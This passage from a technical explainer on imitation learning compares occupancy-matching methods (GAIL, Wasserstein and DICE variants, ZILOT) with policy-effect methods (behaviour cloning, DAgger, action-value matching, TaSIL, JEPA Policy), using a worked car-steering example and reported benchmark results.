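Steering right at the edge also earns more than driving straight in the centre. If these rewards stayed fixed, the learner would have a reason to keep returning to the edge. The loop prevents this by retraining the discriminator. If steering right at the edge grew to 8% of the learner's steps, D would fall to 1/3 and the reward to 0.41. But the correction comes only after the learner has overshot, so large policy updates can make the two networks oscillate. Ho and Ermon limit the size of each update with trust region policy optimisation, which keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones.

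"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the harder tasks. On a humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never scored above 0.6. The two feature-matching methods did well on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but did worse than random actions on a four-legged walker. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one reaching task. All of these tests used the environment that produced the demonstrations, so they did not measure performance under environment shift.

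### What the choice of divergence changes

The same two occupancy measures can be close or infinitely far apart, depending on the divergence. In the table below, the second column uses the occupancies from the table above. In the third column, the learner spends its off-road time in a ditch 6 m from the lane centre instead of on the shoulder 2 m from it. The left edge is 1 m from the lane centre. The Wasserstein figures are based on position only.

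| Divergence | Shoulder at 2 m | Ditch at 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| KL(expert‖learner) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| KL(learner‖expert) | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Wasserstein | 0.25 m | 0.65 m |

KL(expert‖learner) mainly penalises omissions, so minimising it favours a learner that covers everything in the demonstrations. KL(learner‖expert) mainly penalises additions, so minimising it favours a learner that keeps to expert behaviour, even if it omits some of that behaviour. The results differ when the learner cannot represent the expert exactly. Suppose half of the human drivers pass a pothole on the left and half on the right, but the learner can only produce a single-peaked distribution of positions. Minimising the first divergence tends to produce a wide distribution that includes the pothole, while minimising the second tends to produce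 a narrower one on the left or the right.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence adds the KL divergences from each distribution to their average, so it is symmetric between expert and learner and never exceeds 2 log 2, about 1.39. Descriptions of GAIL sometimes differ on which divergence it uses. The survey *Learning from Observation* presents GAIL as minimising KL(learner‖expert), with the reward log D − log(1 − D). When the discriminator is optimal, that reward equals log(ρ_E/ρ_L), which does correspond to KL(learner‖expert), but Ho and Ermon's algorithm uses a different reward. In the example, the survey's reward would be −2.08 for driving straight at the left edge and minus infinity on the shoulder, where Ho and Ermon's is 0.12 and 0.

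Early in training, the learner may visit no state that the expert visited. Zhu and colleagues explain that a Jensen–Shannon discriminator can then saturate, separating the two sets of states perfectly. D and the reward are then 0 in every state the learner visits, so the reward doesn't show the learner how to improve. Real neural discriminators rarely separate the states perfectly, so the learner usually still gets some signal, but it comes from the network's imperfections and not from the divergence.

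The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far probability has to move. It can also be written as a reward moment. Total variation is the largest difference in average reward over all rewards between 0 and 1, while the Wasserstein distance is the largest difference over all rewards that change by at most one point per metre. Wasserstein versions of GAIL train a network, called a critic, to find the reward with the largest difference, and add penalties to keep the critic's slope below 1.

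The designer still has to choose how to measure distance between states. Two positions on either side of a motorway's central barrier are a metre apart on the map but several kilometres apart by road. In *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) replaced the cosine distance in an existing Wasserstein method with Euclidean distance, and the results changed substantially. They also argue that the usual slope penalties on critics restrict the method to Euclidean distance. Their method instead computes the matching between states directly, using a learned distance that is small when the recordings contain a path from one state to the other.

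Such a matching, or *transport plan*, can also supply the rewards. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that pair each state in a run with similar expert states and use the negative of the distance between them as that step's reward. One method builds the pairing greedily as the run proceeds and needs no adversarial training. Another labels previously recorded runs with these rewards, then trains on them with a standard offline learning algorithm. Both ignore the order of states in a run, so they can pair the start of one run with the end of another. Restricting the pairing to nearby time steps reduces such errors.

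### Working from recordings alone

The loop begins by running the policy, which sometimes can't be allowed. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) gives healthcare as an example. Offline methods have to estimate which states a policy would visit without running it.

They can do this because an occupancy measure has to obey a conservation law, the *Bellman flow constraint*. In the discounted version, with γ for the discount factor and ρ(s) for the total over all actions in state s,

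ρ(s) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ ρ(s̃, ã) · P(s | s̃, ã)

where the sum runs over all earlier states s̃ and actions ã. Every visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from somewhere else. Take a car that starts in its lane and has a 3% chance at each step of leaving it for good. With γ = 0.99, its share of time in the lane satisfies ρ = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.97 · ρ, so ρ is about 0.25. This calculation needs only single-step transitions, and recordings contain those.

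DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods use the flow constraint to estimate the ratio w(s, a) = ρ_L(s, a) / ρ_data(s, a). Weighting each pair by w turns an average over the data into an average over the learner's visits. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) explains that neither occupancy has a known formula, but substituting w · ρ_data into the constraint leaves w as the only unknown. An older approach multiplies the ratios of action probabilities along a run, and the product quickly becomes unmanageable. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 300 steps multiplies to about 2.6 trillion. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) notes that the occupancy ratio does not grow with the horizon in this way, though it must still be finite.

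The best-known DICE method for imitation is ValueDICE, from *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. It starts from the fact that KL(ρ_L‖ρ_E) is the largest value, over all functions x(s, a), of

(average of x over ρ_L) − log(average of eˣ over ρ_E)

The demonstrations supply the second average, but the first seems to require the learner's own visits. ValueDICE therefore writes x as a difference between neighbouring steps,

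x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the learner's policy would take there. Along a run, the γν term at each step cancels with the ν term at the next. The average of x over the learner's discounted visits collapses to (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start of a run. The objective then needs only starting states, the demonstrations and the learner's action probabilities.

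This limits what the method can learn offline. The policy now appears only through the actions it would choose in recorded states, which is much the same information behaviour cloning uses. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) show that offline ValueDICE can reduce to behaviour cloning. They also found that behaviour cloning nearly matches the expert in the same tests once its training includes weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. When they kept only some of the steps from the expert's run, ValueDICE stopped working. ValueDICE's early success offline is therefore weak evidence for occupancy matching.

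ValueDICE also has statistical problems. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues point out that its gradients are biased, because the objective contains the logarithm of an average and training uses small batches. If eˣ is 1 for one recorded pair and 9 for another, the logarithm of the average is log 5, or 1.61. Batches of one pair give logarithms of 0 and 2.20, which average 1.10. The cancellation also requires samples from the true discounted visits, which real datasets seldom provide. In the tests on a simulated running robot in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), ValueDICE was sensitive to which algorithm had produced the demonstrations and sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy at all. SoftDICE changes the objective to avoid these problems, and Sun and colleagues report that it recovered the expert's policy from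 a single demonstration.

Offline matching has more to offer when the learner also has a larger set of recordings of mixed quality. A discriminator C trained to separate expert data from the larger set gives the ratio of their frequencies as C/(1 − C), as in *DexDICE* (2026). A value of 0.8 means that a pair is four times as common in the expert data. Yan and colleagues describe how SMODICE, an earlier method that matches states only, turns such ratios into a policy. With R(s) for the logarithm of the ratio, it gives each recorded transition a weight proportional to

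exp[R(s) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s)]

and then runs behaviour cloning on the weighted recordings. V is the Lagrange multiplier for the flow constraint and behaves like a value function, with high values in states that lead towards the expert's.

Suppose drivers in the larger dataset who are on the shoulder steer back onto the road half the time, and V is 2 higher on the road than on the shoulder. With γ = 0.99, the weight on steering back is e^1.98, or about 7.2, times the weight on staying, so the cloned policy steers back 88% of the time. The expert never visited the shoulder, so ordinary behaviour cloning on the demonstrations could not have learned to steer back. Occupancy matching learns it from the larger dataset by giving more weight to the examples where drivers recovered.

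That only works if the recordings contain the recovery. The ratio w is defined only where ρ_data is above zero, so the data have to cover every pair the target policy would visit. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero elsewhere, which rules out any action that the data lack. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, requires coverage separately for each destination, time and group of travellers, so data that include every road may still be insufficient. The learned policy also has to choose actions in states to which the corrected occupancy gives no weight. According to *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some DICE methods choose these actions uniformly at random, which would be dangerous in a car.

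Yan and colleagues' Wasserstein method relaxes one coverage condition. The larger dataset does not have to include the expert's states, because the learner can aim for states close to them. The method still penalises the learner for leaving the data.

Errors are also harder to notice offline. An online learner visits the states its discriminator overrates, and the next round of training corrects the mistake, but an offline learner gets no such correction. Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*, argue that discriminators overfit small datasets and that their errors compound as reinforcement learning adds up the false rewards. Their method drops the discriminator and directly learns how much each transition contributes to the long-run mismatch with the expert.

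Jarrett and colleagues use a different method when there are no extra recordings. Their objective is KL(ρ_E‖ρ_L), which splits into the usual behaviour-cloning loss and a term for how probable the expert's states are under the learner. Calculating the second term requires running the policy, so they substitute a model of state frequencies built from the policy network's own outputs. The method beat other offline algorithms in their control and healthcare tests. But it trains on state-action pairs without next states, so its data doesn't show where an action leads. The state model therefore can't estimate which states the policy would reach, though it may well be a useful regulariser.

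### Matching inside a learned model

A learner can also practise in a model of the environment. In *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) train a model of the dynamics on recordings that need not show the task. Their method, ZILOT, then receives a single demonstration, which can be just a list of checkpoints for an object, without actions or exact times.

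At each step, ZILOT uses the model to predict the states that would follow from many candidate action sequences. A second network estimates the number of steps from any state to any checkpoint, which serves as the distance. For each sequence, ZILOT calculates the transport cost between the checkpoints and the run's past and predicted states. It takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost, then plans again. ZILOT therefore keeps comparing occupancies while it acts, unlike a frozen policy, although its networks no longer change.

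Earlier methods for this problem pursued one checkpoint at a time. Rupf and colleagues prove that this can fail even when the learner is optimal at reaching each checkpoint. In their example, an agent starts at position 0 and must pass through 1 and then 2. One action leads straight to position 1, but into a dead end. Another leads to position 1 on a track that continues to 2, but fails with probability p each time it is tried. With p = ½, the second action takes two steps on average, so the best policy for reaching position 1 always chooses the dead end. Similarly, a robot arm throws a cube at the first checkpoint because that is fastest, and then cannot reach the cube to move it to the next one. The problem does not occur if each checkpoint specifies the complete state.

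The table shows the average share of checkpoints reached in the right order. Both baselines pursue one checkpoint at a time, the first with a learned policy and the second with the same kind of planner as ZILOT.

| Task | Baseline with learned policy | Baseline with planner | ZILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a cube | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Picking and placing a cube | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
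| Two-legged running and flips | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Point in a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The second baseline is the better comparison because it differs from ZILOT mainly in the objective. ZILOT's largest gain was in the sliding task, where the table is slippery and extends beyond the arm's reach, so a careless push can put the cube permanently out of reach. ZILOT did slightly worse in the maze, where the agent can always turn back, because it sometimes gives up precision at one waypoint for a closer overall match. Short-sightedness seems to be a serious problem mainly where mistakes are hard to undo.

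ZILOT's weak point is its model, whose prediction errors grow with the length of the plan. ZILOT therefore plans only a limited number of steps ahead, which can bring back some short-sightedness.

### Costs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps. Ho and Ermon report that it took about as many steps as training the experts from the true reward. They suggest starting from a behaviour-cloned policy to save time. Other methods reuse experience from earlier in training, but Jarrett and colleagues object that this changes the objective, because these methods match the expert to a mixture of all the learner's past policies.

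Training can also be unstable, because the reward changes whenever the discriminator does. Removing the separate discriminator does not necessarily solve this. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that ValueDICE still must find a saddle point, with one network maximising the objective that the other minimises. Sikchi and colleagues avoid the two-player problem, but they found that updates for neighbouring states could conflict, so they had to modify the gradients to keep training stable.

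The most important limitation under environment shift is that the target occupancy depends on the dynamics in which it was recorded. Suppose gusts push the car from the lane centre to the left edge on 5% of steps, and steering right always brings it back on the next step. In the long run, the human spends 4.8% of steps at the edge. If slower steering brings the car back only half the time, the same driving rule puts it at the edge on 9.1% of steps. If the gusts are unavoidable and steering right is still the best response, no policy can get back to 4.8%. An occupancy matcher then aims for the closest achievable occupancy as measured by its divergence, which may not suit the task.

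Keeping the discriminator from the original environment would not help either. After a perfect match, D is ½ for every pair the expert visits, so these pairs all earn the same reward and the discriminator no longer contains information about which of them matter.

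## How policy-effect matching works

Occupancy matching sets a target for how often the learner visits each state and uses reinforcement learning to find actions that meet it. Policy-effect matching starts with the actions, which its simplest version copies from recordings. The other versions try to supply what the recordings lack, such as the right action in unfamiliar states or how serious a wrong action is.

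### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning needs only recorded states and actions. For N recorded steps, the usual loss is

loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

and the output is a policy that gives the recorded actions high probability. The logarithm makes the learner reproduce the expert's frequencies instead of always choosing the commonest action. Take the driver who steers right on 80% of the steps spent at the left edge and drives straight on the rest. A learner that steers right there with probability 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 in that state, while one that does so with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.93.

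Even with unlimited data, a cloned policy can match the expert's action probabilities only as far as its own information allows. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) makes this condition explicit. Suppose a human driver brakes at a crossing whenever a pedestrian is waiting, which happens on 30% of approaches, but the car's camera cannot see the pavement. The best cloned policy brakes at random on 30% of approaches, whether or not anyone is waiting.

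The loss has no term for a state that never appears in the recordings. If no recorded driver went onto the shoulder, a policy that steers back from it and a policy that carries on along it can have the same loss. The trained learner's behaviour there depends on how its model extrapolates. A linear rule fitted near the lane centre would steer back harder on the shoulder, and a nearest-neighbour rule would copy the action from the closest recorded position. A neural network's behaviour depends on its architecture, starting weights and regularisation, and is hard to predict.

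A single-peaked policy over continuous actions has the same problem as in the example of the pothole that drivers pass on either side. If the policy outputs a normal distribution of fixed width, minimising the logarithmic loss is the same as minimising squared error, so the best prediction is the average action. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a drone flying through a forest, where the average of the expert's actions points straight at each tree.

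Supervised learning can still be a good way to imitate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that cloning human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods compared with it could not. When a cloned policy fails, the survey recommends looking for the cause in data coverage, history length, training choices and deployment shift, which seems sound.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

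DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from the objective

minimise over π: the average disagreement between π and the expert, over the states that π reaches

Behaviour cloning replaces those states with the ones the expert reaches. The original objective is much harder to minimise, because any change to the policy also changes the states in the average. The problem is generally not convex, even if the disagreement in each separate state is. DAgger avoids this difficulty by holding the states fixed while it trains, then collecting new ones:

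1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and retrain on the whole set.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds and outputs the policy that does best in validation. If the first policy drifts onto the shoulder, the expert labels the shoulder states with "steer back", and the next policy trains on those examples.

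The early policies can make so many mistakes that they visit states a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose a share of the actions during data collection, and this share shrinks from round to round. In their tests, though, the simplest version, in which the learner chooses every action after the first round, often worked best.

DAgger's theoretical guarantees depend on retraining on all the data, because this selects the policy that would have done best over every round so far, a strategy known in online learning as "follow the leader". An earlier method, forward training, learned a separate policy for each time step, using states produced by the policies for the earlier steps. A 300-step drive would need 300 policies, and training could not stop before the last one. DAgger produces one policy that is used at every step. Ross and colleagues tested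 it on steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It did better than the earlier methods on both.

DAgger's main drawback is the amount of the expert's time it takes. The expert has to say what they would do in situations they did not get into themselves, perhaps thousands of times. A program can sometimes do this instead, as the map-based teacher did for openpilot's driving model. DAgger also can't help much if the learner's mistakes are irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, because there is no recovery for the expert to teach. In the worst case, Ross and colleagues can't guarantee any improvement over cloning.

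DAgger doesn't solve the drone problem either. The expert's new labels still point left in some runs and right in others, so a learner that fits their average still hits the first tree in its path. The loss measures only how far the learner's action is from the expert's, regardless of how much that difference affects the outcome.

### Matching action values

A value-based loss measures that difference in reward. The derivation begins with a run in which one driver hands over to the other. Let Jₖ be the expected total reward when the expert makes the first k decisions and the learner makes the rest. Then J₀ is the learner's own score and J_T is the expert's, so

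imitation gap = Σₜ (Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁)

with t running from 1 to T. The runs behind Jₜ and Jₜ₋₁ have the expert in charge before step t and the learner in charge after it, so they differ only in who decides at step t. Write Q_L(s, a) for the total reward to expect after action a in state s if the learner makes all later decisions. (It also depends on the step number, which the notation leaves out.) Each difference is then a comparison of two actions in a state that the expert reached:

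imitation gap = Σₜ E_expert [ Q_L(sₜ, expert's action) − Q_L(sₜ, learner's action) ]

Now let the learner drive first and the expert take over. The same argument gives

imitation gap = Σₜ E_learner [ Q_E(sₜ, expert's action) − Q_E(sₜ, learner's action) ]

where the average is over states that the learner reached, and Q_E assumes that the expert makes all later decisions. Both formulas are forms of the *performance difference lemma*, and both are exact. The reward moments behind occupancy matching give a third expansion of the same quantity:

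imitation gap = Σₜ ( E_expert [R(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_learner [R(sₜ, aₜ)] )

A three-step drive shows how they divide up the loss. The car starts in its lane and earns one point for each step it begins there. The expert always stays in the lane, and would steer back from the shoulder in one step. The learner swerves onto the shoulder with probability 0.1 at each step in the lane, and then never returns. It begins the three steps in its lane with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so it averages 2.71 points, 0.29 fewer than the expert's 3.

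In the reward expansion, the gap comes from being on the shoulder, with 0.10 at step 2 and 0.19 at step 3. In the expansion over the expert's states, the whole gap comes from swerving. A swerve at step 1 loses 1.9 points, because the learner will not recover, and a swerve at step 2 loses 1 point. Each has probability 0.1, so the terms are 0.19 and 0.10. A swerve at step 3 loses nothing, since the drive is over. In the expansion over the learner's states, a swerve at step 1 loses only 1 point, because the expert would then steer back, but failing to steer back also counts as a loss. The terms are 0.10 for swerving at step 1, 0.09 for swerving at step 2 and 0.10 for remaining on the shoulder at step 2.

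The *recoverability constant*, μ, is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. Here it is 1 point, however long the drive. If the shoulder were a cliff, the loss from an early swerve would grow with the number of steps left. This constant determines how well the interactive methods can limit the build-up of errors.

The learner knows neither the reward nor the action values, so it cannot calculate any of these expansions. Swamy and colleagues replace the unknown function with the worst one in a chosen set, as GAIL does with rewards. The three expansions lead to three kinds of method with different requirements.

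| What the method matches | States in the average | Runs the learner during training? | Asks the expert for new labels? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Expert's and learner's | Yes | No | GAIL |
| Action values, off-policy | Expert's | No | No | Behaviour cloning, ValueDICE, AdVIL |
| Action values, on-policy | Learner's | Yes | Yes | DAgger, DAeQuIL |

It may seem odd that behaviour cloning counts as matching action values when it never estimates one. The explanation lies in the set of functions. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discriminator may use any function of state and action between −T and T. In each state it will assign T to the actions the expert takes more often than the learner and −T to the others. The worst-case gap is then

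2T · Σₜ E_expert [ TV(π_E(· | sₜ), π_L(· | sₜ)) ]

Minimising this means copying the expert's action probabilities, which is behaviour cloning with a different measure of distance. A value-based method can ignore harmless differences only if the designer restricts the set to functions for which they are harmless.

AdVIL is an off-policy method that trains such a function using only the expert's recordings. It alternates between training a network that scores actions and training the policy. The scoring network learns to widen the gap between its scores for the expert's recorded actions and for the learner's actions in the same states, while the policy learns to narrow that gap. The objective resembles that of ValueDICE but contains no logarithm of an average, so it avoids the bias that comes with small batches. On simulated control tasks, AdVIL performed as well as ValueDICE with about a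 tenth of the computation. But it only matched behaviour cloning on most of them, so these tests give little reason to prefer learned values when cloning already works.

DAeQuIL follows DAgger's loop, but in each round it also finds the function that best separates the learner's actions from the expert's labels, and retrains the policy against all the functions found so far. Swamy and colleagues tested it on a toy problem in which a drone flies through a forest. They restricted the functions to ones that measure whether the drone swerves out of a tree's way, in either direction. DAeQuIL then got through the forest, while DAgger crashed, but the designers had to know in advance that the direction did not matter. AggreVaTe, a 2014 method by Ross and Bagnell, instead estimates an action's value by having the learner try the action and the expert finish the run, then measuring the resulting cost.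 This requires a measurable cost, which many imitation problems lack.

The on-policy methods have to search a more complicated set of functions than reward matching, because an action's value depends on the reward, the dynamics and later actions. The set is larger still for off-policy methods, since the later actions could come from any policy the learner might adopt. But finding the policy is easier than in reward matching. Swamy and colleagues imagine a tree in which each action leads to a new state. With three actions and ten steps, there are 59,049 possible paths, and a reward matcher may have to search all of them because an early choice changes everything after it. A value matcher is given one state at each step and chooses among three actions there, so it has only 30 options to consider.

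### Two meanings of "local"

All of these methods look local compared with occupancy matching, but "local" can mean two things. A loss may be local because it scores one decision at a time, or because it takes the states as given and ignores which states the learner will visit.

| Method | Scores one decision at a time? | Ignores which states the learner will reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | Yes |
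| Action values, off-policy | Yes | Yes |
| Action values, on-policy (including DAgger) | Yes | No |
| GAIL | No | No |

Action-value methods score single decisions, using a value function that sums up each decision's long-term consequences in one number. On-policy, they are local only in the sense that they score decisions one at a time. Off-policy, they are also local in the sense that they compare decisions only in recorded states. The learner's future still enters through Q_L, but no decision is compared on the shoulder because the recordings don't include it. A loss that is local in both senses can still bear on whole sequences. The behaviour-cloning loss, for example, also measures the divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over sequences.

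DAgger also differs from GAIL in that it keeps the states fixed while it retrains, so the policy gets no credit for an action that leads to easier states. Only the next round of data reflects the change. Suppose a learner cannot reproduce the expert's steering on a gravel verge. GAIL can reward it for staying away from the verge, whereas DAgger keeps training it to drive there. Swamy and colleagues point out that DAeQuIL also keeps the states fixed during retraining, and so does not quite solve the on-policy problem as they define it. To do so, it would have to collect new runs after every small update.

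### Matching the expert's reactions

A learner that cannot practise or query the expert has to get more out of the states the expert visited. *Taylor Series Imitation Learning*, or TaSIL (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), does this by copying how the expert's action would change if the state changed slightly. It applies to continuous control with a deterministic expert.

Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre in centimetres and u the steering correction, with dynamics

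xₜ₊₁ = 1.5·xₜ + uₜ

Without steering, any offset grows by half at each step. The expert uses u = −x, which halves the offset instead. If every demonstration starts exactly at the centre, the expert never leaves it, so the recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0. A policy that never steers fits them perfectly. But if a gust pushes the car 1 cm to one side, this policy lets it drift to about 58 cm in ten steps, whereas the expert would have corrected nearly all of the error by then.

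The two policies have the same action at x = 0 but different slopes, 0 and −1. The first-order version of TaSIL adds that difference to the loss:

loss = ½ · [ maxₜ |π_L(xₜ) − π_E(xₜ)| + maxₜ |π_L′(xₜ) − π_E′(xₜ)| ]

averaged over demonstrations, where the prime stands for the derivative with respect to the state. Higher-order versions add second and further derivatives. The inputs are therefore the recordings plus the expert's derivatives along them, and the output is an ordinary policy. In the example, the policy that never steers has a loss of ½ instead of 0.

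TaSIL relies on the expert being robust, in the sense of incremental stability. The analysis treats the learner's mistakes as disturbances to a car that the expert is driving. The condition is that

gap at step t ≤ (an amount that starts from the initial gap and fades with time) + g(largest disturbance so far)

where the *gain* g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. With the expert at the wheel in the example, a constant push of d centimetres per step moves the car by at most d + d/2 + d/4 + …, or 2d. The gain is g(d) = 2d.

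The learner will stay within a given distance of the expert's path if its actions are close enough to the expert's everywhere in a tube of that radius around the path. To stay within 10 cm here, the two policies must differ by no more than 5 cm of steering at every position up to 10 cm from the centre. The policy that never steers exceeds this limit, because it differs from the expert by 10 cm at the edge of the tube. Recordings cover only the middle of the tube, and the derivatives provide an estimate for the rest.

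How many derivatives the learner needs depends on the gain. Suppose it steers with an error of b at the centre and a slope error of m. At distance x from the centre its action is then off by at most b + m·x, which allows x to grow to 2(b + m·x). Solving for the largest possible gap gives

x ≤ 2b / (1 − 2m)

as long as m is below ½. For b = 1 cm and m = 0.1 the car stays within 2.5 cm, and with a perfect slope it would stay within 2 cm. At m = ½ the guarantee breaks down, and for good reason, because a learner whose slope is −0.5 instead of −1 no longer brings the car back at all.

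Plain behaviour cloning controls b but not m. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this is enough if the gain shrinks faster than linearly for small disturbances, for instance like d², because the expert then suppresses small errors so strongly that a smooth learner's slope does not matter. Less robust experts are harder to copy, because the guarantee also requires derivatives to match. If the gain is linear, as in the example, it requires the first derivative to match, and if the gain shrinks only like √d, it requires the second too. In general, a gain like d^(1/r), with r at least 1, requires matching derivatives up to an order p greater than r − 1.

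They tested this on an artificial ten-dimensional system with adjustable gain. Performance began to drop near the predicted threshold for each version of the loss. They then tried the first-order version on simulated walking and running robots, where it needed far fewer demonstrations on the difficult tasks. Behaviour cloning with derivatives nearly matched or beat standard DAgger in every environment, without any interaction.

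However, TaSIL had a good deal of extra information in that comparison, because the experts were neural networks, whose derivatives can be computed exactly. For the humanoid robot, with 376 state variables and 17 actions, the derivatives add 6,392 numbers to each recorded step. Exact derivatives aren't available for a human driver. TaSIL can instead estimate them from the expert's actions at neighbouring states, and Pfrommer and colleagues report similar results that way, but with a human this would mean recording what the driver does after many small nudges. Pfrommer and colleagues also leave learning from camera images to future work.

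Ordinary demonstrations are not a substitute for the expert's derivatives. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, when the dynamics may be unstable, any method that learns without interaction can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. Smooth learners can have the same problem even if the dynamics and the expert are stable. This result presumably doesn't apply to TaSIL because TaSIL uses the expert's derivatives, which ordinary demonstrations don't include.

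### Predicting the action and its outcome together

Recordings also contain what happened after each action, which behaviour cloning leaves out of its loss. Several recent robot-learning methods train the policy to predict this as well. Some predict the future first and then choose an action that fits it.

With unlimited data, this changes nothing. If y is the future and h is the history available to the learner, Yu shows that sampling a future from the expert's distribution, and then sampling the expert's action given that future, leads to

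Σ_y p(y | h) · p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

which is the target of behaviour cloning. Suppose half the drivers pass a pothole on the left. The model predicts "car on the left" half the time and steers left whenever it does, so it steers left half the time, like a cloned policy. Any advantage must therefore come from learning better with limited data or a limited model. (The identity doesn't cover systems that pick only the likeliest future or rank several futures with a separate score.)

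There are good reasons to expect such an advantage. When the car has moved from the left edge to the centre, the driver clearly steered right, whatever the reason. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that the rule from outcomes to actions is often simpler and less random than the expert's policy, to a degree that depends on the environment. But the learner has to act before the outcome happens, so it must rely on a prediction. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a trade-off in which knowing the future state reduces the variance of the action prediction, while errors in the predicted future add bias.

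*JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the two together. It builds on the minimal iterative policy (MIP), a behaviour-cloning method from *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025). MIP produces a rough sequence of actions from the current camera images, then refines it in a second pass. During training, the second pass receives the expert's actions with noise added and learns to remove the noise. Pan and colleagues compared policies on 28 benchmarks and concluded that this combination of noise and supervised refinement explains most of the success of much slower generative policies.

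JEPA Policy adds a second output, which is a compressed description of the camera images a fifth of a second later. The loss is

loss = (squared error of the actions) + λ · (squared error of the future description)

and training adjusts λ so that the future term is usually about a tenth of the action term or less. The recordings already include the later images, so nobody has to label anything new. Predicting a compressed description also spares the model from reproducing textures and lighting. The same encoder produces both the descriptions and the input to the policy, which creates a risk that it will make the future easy to predict by describing all images alike. The action loss works against this, since a policy cannot place a cup without knowing where it is. When Xu and colleagues removed the action loss in one test, the average similarity between descriptions of different images rose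 from 0.02 to 0.92.

The experiments compared several designs on nine simulated manipulation tasks, with three training runs for each. Diffusion Policy, one of the slower generative methods, produces actions by removing noise in 100 passes.

| Design | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 75.1 |
| MIP, actions only | 77.4 |
| Future prediction in a separate branch | 76.3 |
| Separate branches that exchange information | 77.6 |
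| JEPA Policy, one shared network | 83.0 |

JEPA Policy had a higher average success rate than MIP on each of the nine tasks, with an average gain of 5.6 points. These figures use the best of 30 checkpoints from each run, which makes them too optimistic, but the gain was still 5.1 points at the last checkpoint. Part of the 5.6-point gain comes from one failed run on a coffee-making task, where MIP succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 70% and 72.5% in its other two runs. Leaving out that run and the JEPA Policy run with the same random seed would reduce the average gain to about 4.5 points.

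Predicting the future helped only when the prediction error trained the part of the network shared with the actions. Xu and colleagues tested this with one training run on each of eight tasks. When they kept the future prediction but stopped its error from changing the shared part, average success fell from 82.8% to 73.1%, about the same as MIP's 73.8%. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from a better internal representation, which fits Yu's result that the ideal policy is the same.

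On a real two-armed robot, JEPA Policy succeeded in 66.9% of attempts across five tasks, compared with 54.7% for MIP. Across 15 combinations of task and training stage, JEPA Policy did better than MIP in nine, worse in four and the same in two, so chance could explain the difference. Its advantage over Diffusion Policy was larger and much more consistent.

Once the policy is frozen, the robot can also compare each prediction with what the camera shows a fifth of a second later. In simulation, runs that later failed tended to have larger prediction errors at the start. When one failed and one successful run were picked at random, the failed run had the larger early error 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. A given error size means something different on each task, and the signal disappeared when all the tasks were pooled. If calibrated for a particular task, the error could give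 some warning that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, but the policy has no way to use that warning to recover.

JEPA Policy is still local in both senses. Its future term compares a prediction with what followed the expert's action, and no part of the loss measures what the learner's own action would cause. Yu contrasts such methods with planning in a world model, which predicts the outcome of each candidate action and chooses the best. Planning can improve on a poor expert, but it requires a stated goal to rank the outcomes. It also requires knowledge of the effects of actions the expert may never have taken, which demonstrations alone cannot provide.

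## How an imitator's own errors build up over a run

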